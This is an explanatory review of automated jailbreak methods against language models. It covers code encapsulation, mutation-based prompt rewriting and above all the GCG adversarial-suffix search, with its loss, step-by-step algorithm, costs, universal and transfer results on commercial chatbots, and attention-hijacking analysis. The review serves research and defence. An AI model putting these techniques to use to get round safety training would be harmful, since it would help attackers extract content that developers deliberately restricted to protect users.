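# Three kinds of jailbreak attack on language models: code-based encapsulation, mutation-based optimisation and adversarial suffix optimisation

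## Jailbreak attacks and the three groups

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it would refuse if asked plainly. ChatGPT users wrote the first widely shared jailbreaks by hand, soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022, and posted them on social media. Since mid-2023, researchers have also published methods that generate jailbreaks automatically. Five of these methods, dating from July 2023 to October 2024, illustrate three strategies: presenting the request as a programming task, rewriting natural-language prompts until one works, and searching for a string of tokens to add to the end of the request.

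A jailbreaker is usually the user, and tries to get past the limits that the developer trained into the model. Prompt injection is a different attack, in which an attacker tries to make a model follow instructions planted in material it reads for someone else, such as a web page or an e-mail.

### From next-token prediction to refusal

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this as p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The chat program picks a token on the basis of those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply y₁ … yₕ to a prompt x is therefore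 a product:

p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₕ | x, y₁, …, yₕ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on the reply's earlier tokens, so the opening strongly affects what follows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after some request a model gives probability 0.97 to openings that apologise and 0.01 to openings that agree. If the reply does open with agreement, the model continues from there, and a refusal seldom comes right after an agreement to help.

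In pretraining, a chatbot's language model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, and picks up the abilities and information that text contains, including harmful ones. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The usual technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people say which replies they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the training procedure adjusts the language model towards replies that score well. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches the model to refuse certain kinds of request. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the example of GPT-4 and Claude, which OpenAI and Anthropic respectively trained to refuse requests for harmful information.

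A language model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other reply. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) observe in *GPTFUZZER* that refusals usually begin with a stock apology, and safety training has made these openings very probable after certain requests. The training has probably not removed the model's ability to answer those requests. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) argue in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that reinforcement learning only shifts probability among things a model can already do, though the evidence they rely on comes from studies of reasoning, not safety.

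Newer models have more layers of defence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which Shida and colleagues tested, combines RLHF with an instruction hierarchy and deliberative alignment. The instruction hierarchy ranks the system's instructions above the user's, and in deliberative alignment the model reasons about whether a request is safe before it answers. Developers may also run separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs.

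### Why safety training fails

The most cited explanation comes from Wei and colleagues, who proposed two failure modes, designed attacks based on them and tested whether the attacks worked.

Wei and colleagues call one of these competing objectives. A chat model's training rewards it for producing likely text, following instructions and being safe, and an attacker can word a prompt so that a safe reply would score badly on the first two. In one test, the attacker told the model to start its reply with a particular cheerful phrase. The instruction is harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply begins with that phrase, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a simple greeting, the figure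 fell to 6%. The set was small, so the difference is between seven requests and two, and neither version worked on Claude v1.3. A second pair of tests gave a similar result on GPT-4, where rules against using the usual vocabulary of refusal succeeded on a quarter of the requests and the reversed rules succeeded on none.

The other failure mode is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested requests written in Base64, a standard scheme for writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could read these requests and answered 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the text; 91% of its replies were unclear.

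Combining techniques worked best. The strongest fixed combination succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. On another 317 requests that had not been used to design the attacks, it succeeded on 93% and 87% respectively. Without any attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. Claude v1.3 also refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other techniques still worked. This is what one would expect if safety training protects against little beyond the cases it includes.

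Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not solve either problem. Competing objectives arise from what the training rewards, regardless of the model's size, and mismatched generalisation may get worse as a model learns to read more kinds of input. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter cannot detect harmful content in a message it cannot decode.

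The paired tests are good evidence that particular ingredients matter, and the Base64 comparison is hard to explain without something like mismatched generalisation. But Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. The two modes also overlap, since the best attacks drew on both. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the pair as a prominent hypothesis and the specific causes as insufficiently understood. Shida and colleagues report newer results from gpt-oss-20b that fit the hypothesis but add little weight to it. One framing technique succeeded in 14.3% of cases and a combination of three in 71.4%, but those percentages are one and five out of seven categories of request, and the paper gives a solo result for only one of the three techniques.

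### What each group of attacks changes

If a model refuses a request, an attacker can change the request's form, the wording within or around it, or the tokens that follow it.

In code-based encapsulation, the attacker changes the form of a request by some rule and presents the result as part of a programming task, together with what the model needs to recover the original. The example is *CodeChameleon* (February 2024), in which Lv, Wang and colleagues reasoned that most RLHF data is ordinary prose, so safety training doesn't cover requests written as code. The attack exploits this mismatched generalisation, and it depends on the target model (the model under attack) being good enough at code to work out the original request.

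In mutation-based optimisation, a program rewords natural-language prompts, usually with the help of another language model, tries the results on the target, and keeps those that score well. GPTFuzzer (September 2023) mutates templates, which are reusable texts with a slot for any request. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, November 2023) introduced ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request itself and then sets it inside a task. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (October 2024) presents an agent that explores attack strategies on its own over a long run. It is a different method from the earlier AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that several of the other papers compare against. Mutation can exploit either failure mode, since a role-play template sets instruction-following against safety and an odd enough paraphrase may lie outside the safety data.

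Adversarial suffix optimisation leaves the user's request intact and adds tokens after it. A search procedure chooses those tokens to minimise a loss, a number that falls as the reply the attacker wants becomes more probable. Zou and colleagues published the standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in July 2023. GCG aims for an affirmative opening to the reply, similar to the cheerful phrase in the tests by Wei and colleagues, but an algorithm finds the input, which need not make sense. These suffixes tend to look random and so to have high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model.

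These three groups are a working classification for comparing the five methods, and other researchers group attacks differently. For example, Ding and colleagues separate manual from learning-based attacks, while Lv and colleagues divide them into human-designed prompts, optimisation and unusual encodings. The groups used here also overlap, since one of the tasks in which ReNeLLM can place a request is code completion.

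The groups also differ in their threat models, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can see, do and spend. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies, distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the loss. A grey-box attacker sees limited signals such as token probabilities, and a black-box attacker sees only the model's replies. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) recognises only two levels and counts attacks that use token probabilities as white-box. GCG needs gradients, which makers of commercial chatbots do not provide, so an attacker computes the suffix on a surrogate model whose weights are public and then tries it on the commercial one. Success on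 a model for which the attack was not optimised is called transfer.

### Counting successes

Nearly all of these papers summarise their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model, and the choice can greatly affect the ASR because some replies fall between refusal and answer. Yu and colleagues distinguish four grades. In a full refusal, the model declines outright. In a partial refusal, it takes on the role the prompt assigns but withholds the forbidden content. In partial compliance, it supplies the content with warnings, and in full compliance, without them. They count both kinds of compliance as jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues labelled replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, without scoring its quality or accuracy, so their figures measure how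 often refusal breaks down, not how useful the answers would be to a criminal.

Hand labelling is too slow for an attack that must check thousands of replies, and three kinds of automatic judge are common:

- A keyword rule looks for stock phrases of refusal, and counts a reply without them as a success. It costs almost nothing, but misses refusals in unfamiliar words and can pass a reply that is merely off the subject.
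- A trained classifier is a smaller model that has learned from replies with human labels. GPTFuzzer uses one of these, a version of the language model RoBERTa that Yu and colleagues trained for the purpose.
- A language model as judge reads the reply and decides according to written criteria. Lv and colleagues used GPT-4 in this way. Such a judge copes better with unusual phrasing than a keyword rule, at a higher cost in time and money.

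The choice of judge can raise or lower the measured attack success rate (ASR). Ding and colleagues scored ReNeLLM with both a keyword judge and GPT-4. With GPT-4 as the target, the ASR was 71.6% under the keyword judge and 58.9% under the GPT-4 judge. With Anthropic's Claude 2 as the target, the keyword judge gave the lower figure, 60.0% compared with 69.6%. Subtracting a few points therefore can't reliably correct for a lenient judge.

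The number of attempts matters at least as much. ReNeLLM's ASR on GPT-4 rose from 58.9% to 96.0% when Ding and colleagues generated six candidate prompts for each request and counted a success if any one of them worked. Both measurements are legitimate, and the second matters more to an attacker with time to spare, but a table that compares one method's single attempt with another's best of six does not show which method is stronger. A low ASR can also mislead. Hong and colleagues found that it sometimes reflects a model's failure to carry out the transformed request rather than stronger safety.

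GCG, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon were all evaluated on AdvBench, a benchmark Zou and colleagues made to test GCG. One part contains 500 harmful strings, averaging 16 tokens, and an attack succeeds only if the model produces the exact string. The other part, which later papers mostly use, lists harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, and any reasonable attempt by the model to carry out the instruction counts as a successful attack. Zou and colleagues report 500 behaviours, while Ding and colleagues and Lv and colleagues count 520 in the set they used.

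People wrote only a small part of AdvBench. Zou and colleagues composed 100 strings and 50 behaviours themselves, then repeatedly showed five of them at a time to a language model without safety training and had it write ten more. A list made this way would probably repeat a few themes, and there is some sign that it does: when Ding and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the behaviours into 13 categories from OpenAI's usage policy, six categories were empty. Lv and colleagues added 300 requests from two other collections, for 820 in all. For GPTFuzzer, Yu and colleagues used 100 questions from two human-written datasets instead of AdvBench, because they considered these closer to what real users ask. The success rates reported in the GPTFuzzer and GCG papers therefore do not measure the same thing.

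## How GCG finds an adversarial suffix

Earlier methods than Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) also searched for text that would change a model's reply, but they did badly against chat models. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, published in June 2023, a month before GCG, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested two of these methods on Vicuna, an open-weight chat model built from Meta's LLaMA. ARCA improves a string one token at a time, and GBDA adjusts a probability distribution over tokens. Each method could choose up to 30 tokens and only had to make Vicuna produce one to three toxic words. When the chosen tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

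The searches could have failed on Vicuna because it was robust or because they were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested them on GPT-2, a small older model, using problems that a brute-force search had already solved. ARCA solved 11.1% of these and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to choose, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Both searches missed most of the known answers, so their failure on Vicuna was not evidence that it was safe. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search over text would break such models. Carlini and Nasr also co-wrote the GCG paper, which introduced such a search.

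The chat format is part of the difficulty. A chat program puts the user's message inside a template, after the developer's instructions and before a marker that opens the assistant's turn. An attacker can change the message but not the marker, so the marker separates the chosen tokens from the reply they have to influence. The tokens don't have to go at the end of the message, and *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) also tests placing them before the request.

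### The loss, and why the target is only an opening

Zou and colleagues fix a target, a string of tokens y₁ … yₕ with which they want the reply to begin. The loss is the negative logarithm of that string's probability:

L(x) = −log p(y₁ … yₕ | x)

Here x is the whole input, including the template, the request and the suffix. The probability of the target is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. If the model assigns the tokens of a three-token target probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.45, each given the tokens before it, the product is 0.135 and the loss is about 2.0. The loss would be zero if the target were certain.

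The harmful answer itself makes a poor target for the optimisation. Most requests have many possible answers, and the one the attacker wrote down might be improbable even for a model that was willing to help. That answer would fit only one request, while Zou and colleagues wanted a suffix that worked on many. The attacker would also have to know the full answer already, and so would have little need for the model.

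They therefore chose an affirmative opening that restates the request, such as "Sure, here is a recipe for bread:" for a request for a bread recipe. The model writes the rest of the reply itself. Carlini and colleagues had observed in their own experiments that a model that started with harmful output went on producing it without further steering. A short, fixed target also takes little compute to score. The program runs the model once over the input and the target together and reads off the probability of each target token, without generating a reply.

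The target restates the request so that the search is much less likely to settle on a suffix that changes the subject. Attacks that used images had often succeeded by targeting only the first token of the reply. With text, however, a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would make "Sure" a very probable first word without producing the content the attacker wanted.

A low loss does not guarantee a jailbreak, because the model may open with agreement and then decline, or agree and write something useless. The loss does not measure either failure, so for harmful behaviours Zou and colleagues counted successes using the model's actual replies.

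### One step of the search

Minimising the loss is hard because tokens are discrete. An attacker can change an image by a tiny amount in whatever direction lowers the loss, but can only change a token by replacing it with another. Trying every suffix is also impossible. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

A simpler plan is to change one token at a time, always making the swap that lowers the loss most. This is greedy coordinate descent, where each position in the suffix is a coordinate. It still takes too much computation. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 640,000 swaps, and the program would have to run the model on all of them before each change. GCG uses gradients to decide which swaps to test.

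A gradient can only be taken with respect to a continuous input, so GCG uses each token's one-hot vector, a list of numbers as long as the vocabulary with a one in the token's place and zeros everywhere else. The language model's first layer in effect multiplies this vector by a table to get the token's embedding, the list of numbers that the later layers operate on. This multiplication also works for vectors containing fractions, so the loss is a smooth function of the vector, even though only one-hot vectors correspond to real text.

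Write gᵢ for the gradient at position i of the suffix. It has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, and the estimated effect of replacing the current token a with another token b is

change in loss ≈ gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a)

The second term is the same for every b, so ranking the possible replacements at a position only requires sorting the entries of gᵢ. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give an estimate for every possible swap. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method to find single-character changes that would make a classifier mislabel a news story.

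With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, one step of GCG goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at each of the 20 suffix positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative entries, which are the ones that the estimate favours.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random, choosing a position and then a token from its shortlist.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 resulting suffixes to get its exact loss.
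5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss, and begin the next step from there.

Each step draws 512 swaps uniformly at random from the 5,120 on the shortlists, so it tests at most a tenth of them. A token that barely made its shortlist is as likely to be tested as the one at the top. GCG uses the gradient only to make the shortlists, then chooses among the tested swaps by their exact losses. The published algorithm adopts the best of the 512 even if the current suffix has a lower loss, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

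### A worked step

Why not simply make the swap that the gradient recommends? The estimate describes what would happen if the one-hot vector moved a very small way towards the new token. A real swap moves it the whole way, and the loss may curve back up in between. Suppose that the current loss is 2.0 and that a step tests only three swaps, A, B and C, at different positions:

| Swap | Position | Predicted change | Predicted loss | Exact loss | Probability of target |
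|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| A | 4 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| B | 11 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| C | 17 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.15 |

A has the best gradient estimate, but it actually raises the loss slightly. GCG computes the exact loss for all three and keeps B, which lowers the loss by 0.5. This multiplies the target's probability by e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65, raising it from about 0.14 to 0.22. The next step computes new gradients with B in place. A's estimate may then be quite different, because a token's effect depends on the tokens around it.

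### AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA

Almost every part of GCG had appeared in earlier work, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. The closest predecessor is AutoPrompt, which Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) built to find out what language models had learned in pretraining. It searches for added tokens that draw out a model's knowledge of facts or its judgement of whether a film review is favourable. Like GCG, it ranks replacement tokens by gradient and then computes exact scores for a shortlist.

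AutoPrompt chooses one position before each step and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG considers replacements at all 20 positions. In the worked example, a step limited to position 4 could have tested A but not B. Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change but found that it had a surprisingly large effect. A plausible reason is that many positions have no good replacement at a given step, so choosing the position in advance wastes many steps.

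"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" compares AutoPrompt and GCG using the same number of evaluations per step, so the comparison is mostly fair. But AutoPrompt draws each step's swaps from one position's shortlist, which holds only 256 tokens, so it would have had at most 256 different swaps to compare in a batch of 512. Some of GCG's advantage may come simply from having a wider range of swaps to choose from.

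ARCA, from *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023), also works through the positions one at a time, but gets a better estimate by taking gradients at several possible tokens instead of only at the current one. Zou and colleagues thought that a version of ARCA that considered every position at once might well beat GCG, but they kept to the simpler method.

PEZ and GBDA optimise mostly in a continuous space, without swapping tokens. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) designed PEZ mainly to find text prompts for image generators. PEZ keeps a list of embeddings that need not match any real token. At each step it finds the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient there, and uses it to adjust the stored embeddings. Small adjustments can therefore build up until the nearest token changes. At the end, PEZ replaces each embedding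 with the nearest real one.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA to fool text classifiers. GBDA gives every token at every position a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The model then receives a blend of token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities with some random noise added, so gradient descent can adjust the scores. Once the scores have settled, GBDA draws tokens from the distribution and checks whether they work.

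Both methods have to convert their results from the continuous space back to text, and an attack can fail at this step. Zou and colleagues remark that attacking a chat model through embeddings alone is relatively trivial. However, the resulting embeddings usually don't correspond to any tokens, and a public chatbot accepts only text. GCG avoids this problem because every suffix it evaluates is already made of real tokens.

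GCG is a small advance on AutoPrompt, yet nobody had published it earlier. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because research on attacking language systems had concentrated on classifiers, where the attacker must keep the text's meaning. Fooling a classifier by turning a favourable film review into gibberish proves little. With a chatbot, the attacker cares about the reply, so the input doesn't have to make sense.

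### The cost of a run

GCG makes 512 exact evaluations at each step. Zou and colleagues ran it for 500 steps, so each suffix took 256,000 evaluations and 500 gradient computations. Testing every possible swap would take about 640,000 evaluations for the first step.

A graphics processor can evaluate many suffixes in parallel, so the search takes less time than their number suggests. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports about 1.3 seconds per step for ordinary GCG with 512 candidates against Llama 3, using a single Nvidia H100 data-centre processor. At that rate, 500 steps take about 11 minutes. The implementation stored and reused the model's computations for the unchanging start of the prompt. A larger model or weaker hardware would take longer.

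The attacker does all these evaluations on a model they run themselves, so the maker of a commercial chatbot would not see any of them. The attacker needs hardware and time to carry them out.

### One suffix for many requests

A suffix made for one request may not work on another. A universal suffix works on a wide range of requests, including some that were not used in the search. The idea goes back to Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), who looked for strings that would cause the same error on any input in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They attacked models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where it did follow, adding a single word cut average accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that universal attacks are more dangerous because whoever finds one can publish it, and other people can then use it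 without access to the model's weights or skill in optimisation.

To make a universal suffix, GCG adds up the losses for several requests. Each request has its own target, an affirmative opening that restates the request, but all of them share the same 20 suffix tokens. The program computes a gradient for each request, limits its length so that no single request dominates, then adds the gradients together to make the shortlists of replacement tokens. It keeps the swap with the lowest total loss.

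Suppose GCG is comparing two swaps across two requests. Swap D lowers the loss on the first request by 1.0 but raises it on the second by 0.6, for a total change of −0.4. Swap E lowers the loss on both by 0.3, for a total change of −0.6. GCG chooses E, although D would be better for an attacker interested only in the first request. Over many steps, this favours tokens that help in general over those that suit one request's wording.

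Zou and colleagues used 25 requests. The program starts with one and adds another only when the current suffix works on all those it already has. They found that this gave better results than optimising for all 25 from the start, perhaps because a suffix that already works on a few requests is a better starting point than an arbitrary string.

GCG can also sum losses from several models if they share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because their gradients then have matching entries. Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and another on those two models and two sizes of Guanaco, also an open chat model. The commercial models they later attacked could have different tokenizers, because the finished suffix was entered as ordinary text.

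Optimising a suffix for several requests and models takes more computation. With 25 requests, each of the 512 candidates needs 25 evaluations, or 12,800 per step for each model. A 500-step run therefore needs at most 6.4 million evaluations on one model and 25.6 million on four. Actual runs need fewer because they start with a single request. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes the method as standard but computationally intensive. But the attacker runs the optimisation only once and can reuse the suffix on any number of requests.

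### Results on open models

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with GBDA, PEZ and AutoPrompt on Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each method optimised 20 tokens for 500 steps. The table gives the ASR in per cent for three tasks from AdvBench. In the exact-string task, each method made a separate prompt for each of 100 strings. For single requests, it made a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful behaviours. For the universal suffix, it made one suffix using 25 behaviours and was tested on those 25 and on 100 new ones.

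| Model | Method | Exact strings | Single requests | Universal, 25 used in search | Universal, 100 new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

PEZ and GBDA hardly worked, much as Carlini and colleagues had found for GBDA. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG at eliciting harmful behaviour, and both succeeded on 98% of new requests. Vicuna was evidently easy to attack by any method that tested real token swaps. GCG did better than AutoPrompt on harder tasks. It made Vicuna output exact strings more than three times as often, and on Llama 2 its universal suffix succeeded on 84% of new requests, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's.

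On Llama 2, a single GCG suffix worked on 84% of requests not used to optimise it, while suffixes optimised for individual requests worked on only 56%. This is surprising because one would expect tailored suffixes to work more often. The universal run used more computation, and adding up gradients from many requests may have averaged out errors in the estimates. But AutoPrompt's success rate fell from 45% to 35% under the same change, so optimising over more requests does not help every search method. The 84% also comes from one suffix, and another run might have produced a better or worse result.

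### Transfer to commercial chatbots

The result that drew most attention concerned models whose weights Zou and colleagues did not have. They took the suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on 388 other harmful behaviours with five commercial models of the time. The ASR is again in per cent:

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
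| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and an instruction to open with agreement | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Ensemble | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The figures people usually quote are for an ensemble attack, which tries the three short suffixes and the long one made by joining them, and counts a success if any of the four works. For PaLM 2, Google's model, Zou and colleagues also checked eight replies to each prompt, so a success could come from any of up to 32 replies. The ensemble's 46.9% success rate on GPT-4 is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker could have achieved, but no single suffix worked on more than 34.5% of the requests, and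 GPT-4 answered 8.0% of them with no attack.

The paper's running text gives other transfer figures, including 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and later writers sometimes repeat those. Either set of figures supports the main finding that suffixes computed on small open models also worked on much larger commercial ones, and far more often than the plain instruction to open with agreement. They rarely worked on Claude 2, where the 2.1% success rate amounts to about eight requests out of 388.

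No change to the suffixes helped with every target. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the attack success rate on Claude Instant 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it somewhat on GPT-4. Joining three suffixes greatly improved results on GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 more often failed to parse the longer input and replied with a request for clarification. More optimisation could also reduce success. In the four-model run, average success on the commercial models rose during the first half and then began to fall, even as the loss on the open models kept slowly falling. Zou and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting, in which the suffix becomes too specialised to the models used in the search.

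Using Vicuna probably also helped raise the transfer rates, because its developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies. The wording of the requests mattered too. One of the researchers took the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spent up to 30 seconds rewording each, and got nearly all of them to work.

These results are for models from 2023. Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary findings with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and expected the examples in the paper to stop working. Other researchers have since built many variants of GCG, mostly to make the search faster or the suffixes more transferable. The original method may be much less effective on newer open models. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured an ASR of only 4.0% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, though they ran 200 steps with 100 evaluations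 each, less than a tenth of the evaluations in the original search.

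## Why optimised suffixes work and where they fail

GCG finds a suffix by minimising a loss, so a successful run doesn't explain why the suffix works. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* looks for the reason inside the model. The study mainly used Gemma 2 2B, a small open chat model from Google, and repeated its most important tests on one or both of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. To learn what separates strong suffixes from weak ones, the researchers collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma, each optimised for a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

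### The route through the chat template

All these models are transformers, in which each token has a representation, a list of numbers that every layer updates. Only the attention part of a layer can carry information from one token to a later one, so a suffix can influence the reply only through attention. Researchers can block the flow of information between two groups of tokens by setting the attention between them to zero.

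The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked the routes from the suffix to other tokens, one at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the route to the template tokens just before the reply, which include the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Blocking the route to other tokens, such as the first words of the reply, only occasionally stopped an attack.

GCG's loss rewards only an affirmative opening, but the suffixes it finds evidently do more than produce one. The researchers tested whether the attacks had failed only because cutting the route removed that opening. They wrote the opening into the reply themselves and cut the route again, and for most suffixes more than 60% of the attacks still failed.

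The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request, and copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. This made the failed attack succeed in most pairs. The two experiments are strong evidence that, on Gemma at least, GCG depends on this route and usually needs little else.

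To measure how much a suffix contributes along the route, the study defines a dominance score. Let a be the total attention output at the last template token in some layer, and c the part of it that comes from the suffix. Then

dominance = (c · a) / (a · a)

Suppose a is (4, 0), the suffix contributes (3, 1), and the request and everything else contribute (0.5, −0.5) each. The suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 0.75, and the other two score 0.125 each. The scores always add up to 1.

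Across 30 harmful requests, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text of similar length, including random words, formatting instructions and hand-written jailbreak instructions. In some layers the suffix supplied almost all of the attention output and the request almost none. The study calls this hijacking, and it may explain why the model doesn't refuse, since little information about the request reaches the position from which the reply starts. Later tokens of the reply can still attend directly to the request in the prompt.

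Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to hijack more strongly. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between the two was 0.55 in the layer where the link was clearest, and it was 0.62 in a smaller test on Qwen. The link remained among attacks that the model refused, so it is not just a by-product of success. Both correlations are moderate, so much of the variation between suffixes has other causes. But when the researchers changed the search to favour strong hijacking as well as low loss, the average suffix worked on more requests on all three models (on Gemma, the share rose from 11.2% to 20.9%), which suggests that hijacking contributes to universality.

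The researchers then tried to defend against suffixes by weakening this mechanism. As the model processes a prompt, their method takes the contributions from the user's tokens to the template tokens, picks the 1% with the highest attention scores, and shrinks each to a tenth of its size. It does this to every prompt, so it doesn't need to detect suffixes. The table gives percentages before and after this change. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

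| Model | GCG success | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 56.7 → 55.7 | 65.6 → 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 57.5 → 56.9 | 35.2 → 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 |

The defence left the models about as useful as before. The starting success rate of 60% doesn't measure how vulnerable they are, because the researchers chose the 1,500 test prompts so that 60% would succeed. The paper's text reports a reduction of 2.5 to 10 times, but its figures show 2.5 to 6.4 times. More importantly, the researchers never tried to optimise a suffix against a model with the defence switched on.

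### Low loss without compliance

One would expect the suffix with the lowest loss to be the best attack. Zhou, Lou and colleagues, in *Don't Say No*, plotted loss against ASR for many GCG suffixes and found that it often isn't. They blame the way the loss treats every token of the target alike, when the first few matter most. An invented example with a four-token target shows the problem:

| Suffix | Probability of each target token in turn | Loss |
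|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 1.64 |
| B | 0.80, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 1.76 |

GCG ranks A above B, although the model starts its reply as intended only one time in five with A, compared with four times in five with B. The rest of the time with A, it probably refuses. After starting as intended with B, the model may depart from the target's exact wording, but that wouldn't matter to an attacker.

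Zhou and colleagues responded by giving the early tokens more weight, after which the lowest loss did coincide with the highest ASR in their test. A second problem was that models often produced the whole affirmative opening and then refused in the next sentence. A keyword judge that looks for refusals only near the start of a reply would count some of these replies as successes.

Their final objective therefore has two parts, one that rewards an affirmative opening and one that penalises common refusal phrases anywhere in the reply. Refusals can be penalised this way because they draw on a small stock of phrases, whereas compliant answers vary with the request. The search method is still GCG's. Like the original loss, the new objective doesn't measure the quality of the answer.

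### Why some suffixes transfer

Loss is an even poorer guide to transfer. Zou and colleagues found that running the search too long can lower the loss further while making the suffix transfer worse. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this overfitting in attacks on merged models, which developers make by combining the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model. Their search alternates between improving the suffix and finding the combination of weights that best resists it, which keeps the suffix from overfitting to a single model. They report high success on merged models not used in the search, and argue that the weakness comes from the shared pretrained model.

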